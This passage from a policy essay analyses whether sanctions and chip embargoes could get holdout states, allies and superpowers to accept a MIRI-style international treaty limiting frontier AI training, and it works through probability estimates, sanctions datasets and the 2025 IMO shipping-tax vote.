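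Governments watch one another, though, and the same events affect them all. Suppose conditions favour the coalition half the time, perhaps because Washington and Beijing are working together, and each holdout then has an 80% chance of giving way. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance. Each state still gives way half the time overall, but they now tend to do so together.

| How the decisions are related | All five give way | Both give way, if only two matter |
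|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 25% |
| Partly linked, as in the example | 16% | 34% |
| Every state copies the first | 50% | 50% |

Cutting the number of states that must agree helps more than linking their decisions, at least at this moderate level of linkage. This is a good argument for concentrating on countries that already have many chips, as MIRI recommends. If two allies with large data centres are the only holdouts that matter, and each has an independent 42% chance of giving way, the coalition has about an 18% chance of winning over both.

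Links between states' decisions can also work against the coalition. MIRI warns that if members are not sure they can stop an outsider's project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. A holdout might also see more to gain from training when everyone else has stopped. The ozone treaty is the hopeful precedent, but there is only weak statistical evidence that countries followed their trading partners into it.

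### How long the coalition has

The estimates so far put no limit on how long a government may take to give way. In the HSE dataset, successful sanctions lasted 3.5 years on average for modest demands and 3.7 years for major policy changes. The next table assumes that successes occur at a steady rate consistent with those averages.

| Holdout | Gives way eventually | Within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
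|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with few chips | 62% | 15% | 27% | 47% |
| Ally with large data centres | 42% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| Rival frontier power | 9% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Superpower facing smaller states | 6% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Disputes in TIES end sooner. Morgan and colleagues found that about half the cases with a known ending ended within a year, and three quarters within 2.7 years. At that rate, the small state's one-year figure would double to about 31%. But TIES includes hundreds of trade disputes and threats that senders dropped, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a government would give up frontier AI.

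Forecasts of AI progress suggest that sanctions would have little time to work. When Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025, some independent experts' median dates for AI that could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Sanctions imposed at the start of 2027 would have about a year to work on a state with leading developers if the earliest date is right, and perhaps six years if the latest is.

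The short deadline applies mainly to the rival and the superpower, because the forecasts concern the leading companies. A small state far behind the frontier would take longer, particularly if the leaders had paused and stopped publishing their methods, but research elsewhere would still help it. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Successful sanctions take an average of 3.7 years to change a major policy, and by then a run at the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP could produce what takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP today. The fall is also uneven. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress.

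Threats might save time, since a government that gives in to one does so before an embargo does any damage. A coalition can also prepare its penalties in advance. Neither would do much about a training run that takes only a few months.

### What denial leaves for coercion

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a small holdout that refuses to sign still has to find chips. If c is the chance that coercion works, and d the chance that the embargo stops a holdout that refuses, the chance of avoiding a forbidden training run is

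1 − (1 − c) × (1 − d)

If c is 62% and d is 80% (the latter an invented figure), a holdout has a 92% chance of staying below the cap. The chance that five such states would all stay below it is 67%, compared with 9% if the coalition had to persuade every one of them. To reach 95% for a single state, coercion would have to work 75% of the time if d were 80%, but only 50% of the time if d were 90%. These figures assume that every holdout would train an illegal model if it could, although many small states never would.

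The value of d depends on the cap, because a thousand H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days but need more than three years to reach 10^26. MIRI would also try to keep holdouts from recruiting skilled people. Under its draft, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and would offer former AI developers paid positions in safer work. This could matter a lot, because Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

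Denying chips to an ally with large data centres would have almost no effect at first, because its existing chips would wear out too slowly. Suppose the ally has 100,000 H100s of evenly spread ages, and each lasts six years. After two years of a perfect embargo it would still have about 67,000, enough to reach the treaty's cap in roughly four hours. Success would depend almost entirely on coercion, so the estimate of 42%, or 18% within two years, applies almost unchanged. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, so the founders would have about two years.

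The greatest advantage of MIRI's plan over the alternatives is that both superpowers would be founders, but sanctions data cannot show whether they would sign, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. An American embargo is not a substitute for Chinese consent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, describes Chinese AI researchers as incredibly inventive even though American controls leave them with far less computing power.

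One objection to the draft is that it leaves the world's AI chips in existence, so a member that decided to break out could start a forbidden run quickly and the others would have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would mean a decade or more of rebuilding before anyone could try. Scher and colleagues reply that they want to preserve safe uses of AI, and that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty would probably be enough. Given the timing figures, enforcement would then seem to require sabotage or force, since sanctions could hardly work before the run ended. The draft requires a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A government that left over inspections might comply, but one that left to build superintelligence would have no reason to.

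### Whether smaller states can tip a superpower

The middle-powers plan predicts that members will share the cost of any retaliation, and that the coalition will grow until each superpower sees that it could badly weaken the other by joining. The last superpower outside would then face isolation.

The trade losses alone look too small to produce this. In the earlier invented example, a government valued a decisive lead in AI at twenty years of national income. Suppose complete exclusion from world trade cost a superpower 10% of its income every year for ten years, or one year's income in all. That loss would outweigh the prize only if its leaders put their chance of a decisive lead below 5%. If a coalition could do only a fifth of that damage, the threshold would be 1%. Adding members would raise the threshold, but in this example it couldn't go above 5%.

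The drafters' point about rivalry is more promising. If China joined and accepted inspections, the United States would have less reason to race out of fear of a Chinese lead, and vice versa. But the superpower that joined first would have to stop training while its rival continued, so the plan would need something close to the agreement between superpowers that it was meant to do without.

A critic of the plan objected that Washington could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. A shipping dispute shows how this can happen. In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for rules that would charge ships for their emissions, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. Before the October vote on adopting them, the United States threatened supporters with visa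 restrictions on crews, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. ESG Today's *International Agreement to Decarbonize Shipping Delayed After Threats from U.S* reports that governments then voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

At least 14 of the 63 supporters therefore did not vote against the delay. Some governments had their own doubts, so the threats may not explain all of that, and voting to postpone a rule is easier than leaving a treaty. But the United States needed only a few months and did not have to win over most of the supporters. A compute coalition that had only just reached its threshold of 20% of world GDP could fall below it if one large member left.

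The sanctions data partly support the drafters on retaliation. Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* counts 494 episodes in which a sender with a smaller economy threatened or sanctioned a larger one, 161 of them aimed at the United States. Mertens argues that such senders face more retaliation, but that an international organisation's backing reduces it by coordinating the senders and making their measures look legitimate. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions over American food-labelling rules. The United States repealed the rules and did not retaliate, although its economy was nearly seven times the size of theirs combined. But the labels mattered little to American power, and the United States has since paralysed the organisation's appeals process.

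The drafters accept that the first version of their plan did not deal with bilateral pressure. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and say governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. A country would be hard to buy off if its leaders believed that even a good outcome of the race would leave their state under permanent American control. The American campaign over the criminal court supports this, because governments that valued the court were more likely to refuse Washington's demands. The penalties are less convincing, because they would make governments warier of joining and members would have to impose them on a partner that had just gained American protection.

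States would also have to hold to their convictions when offered better deals. Forethought, an AI research organisation, argues that middle powers should help the United States beat China to superintelligence and bargain for a share of the benefits while Washington still needs them. It addresses this advice to many of the states the coalition would need most, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises the argument of another critic, Leicht, that middle powers' domestic rules never did much to constrain frontier developers and are now counterproductive. This objection is weaker against an embargo on lithography machines or processors, which gives smaller states a kind of leverage that domestic rules do not.

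That leverage depends on very few governments. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each had an 80% chance of resisting American pressure, all three would hold out about half the time, or 73% of the time if each had a 90% chance. Even at 90% each, a ten-member coalition that needed every member would hold together only 35% of the time. The plan would be stronger if it recruited the chip suppliers first and treated the GDP threshold as secondary, although South Korea and Taiwan depend heavily on American military protection.

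The critic also doubted that there would be enough time for sanctions to work. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The drafters largely agree, and give this as the reason for the plan's right of self-defence. They add that harsh economic measures could slow a superpower's programme while the middle powers strengthened their military deterrence. The sanctions would then be a form of denial, and their value would depend on how many months of training they prevented.
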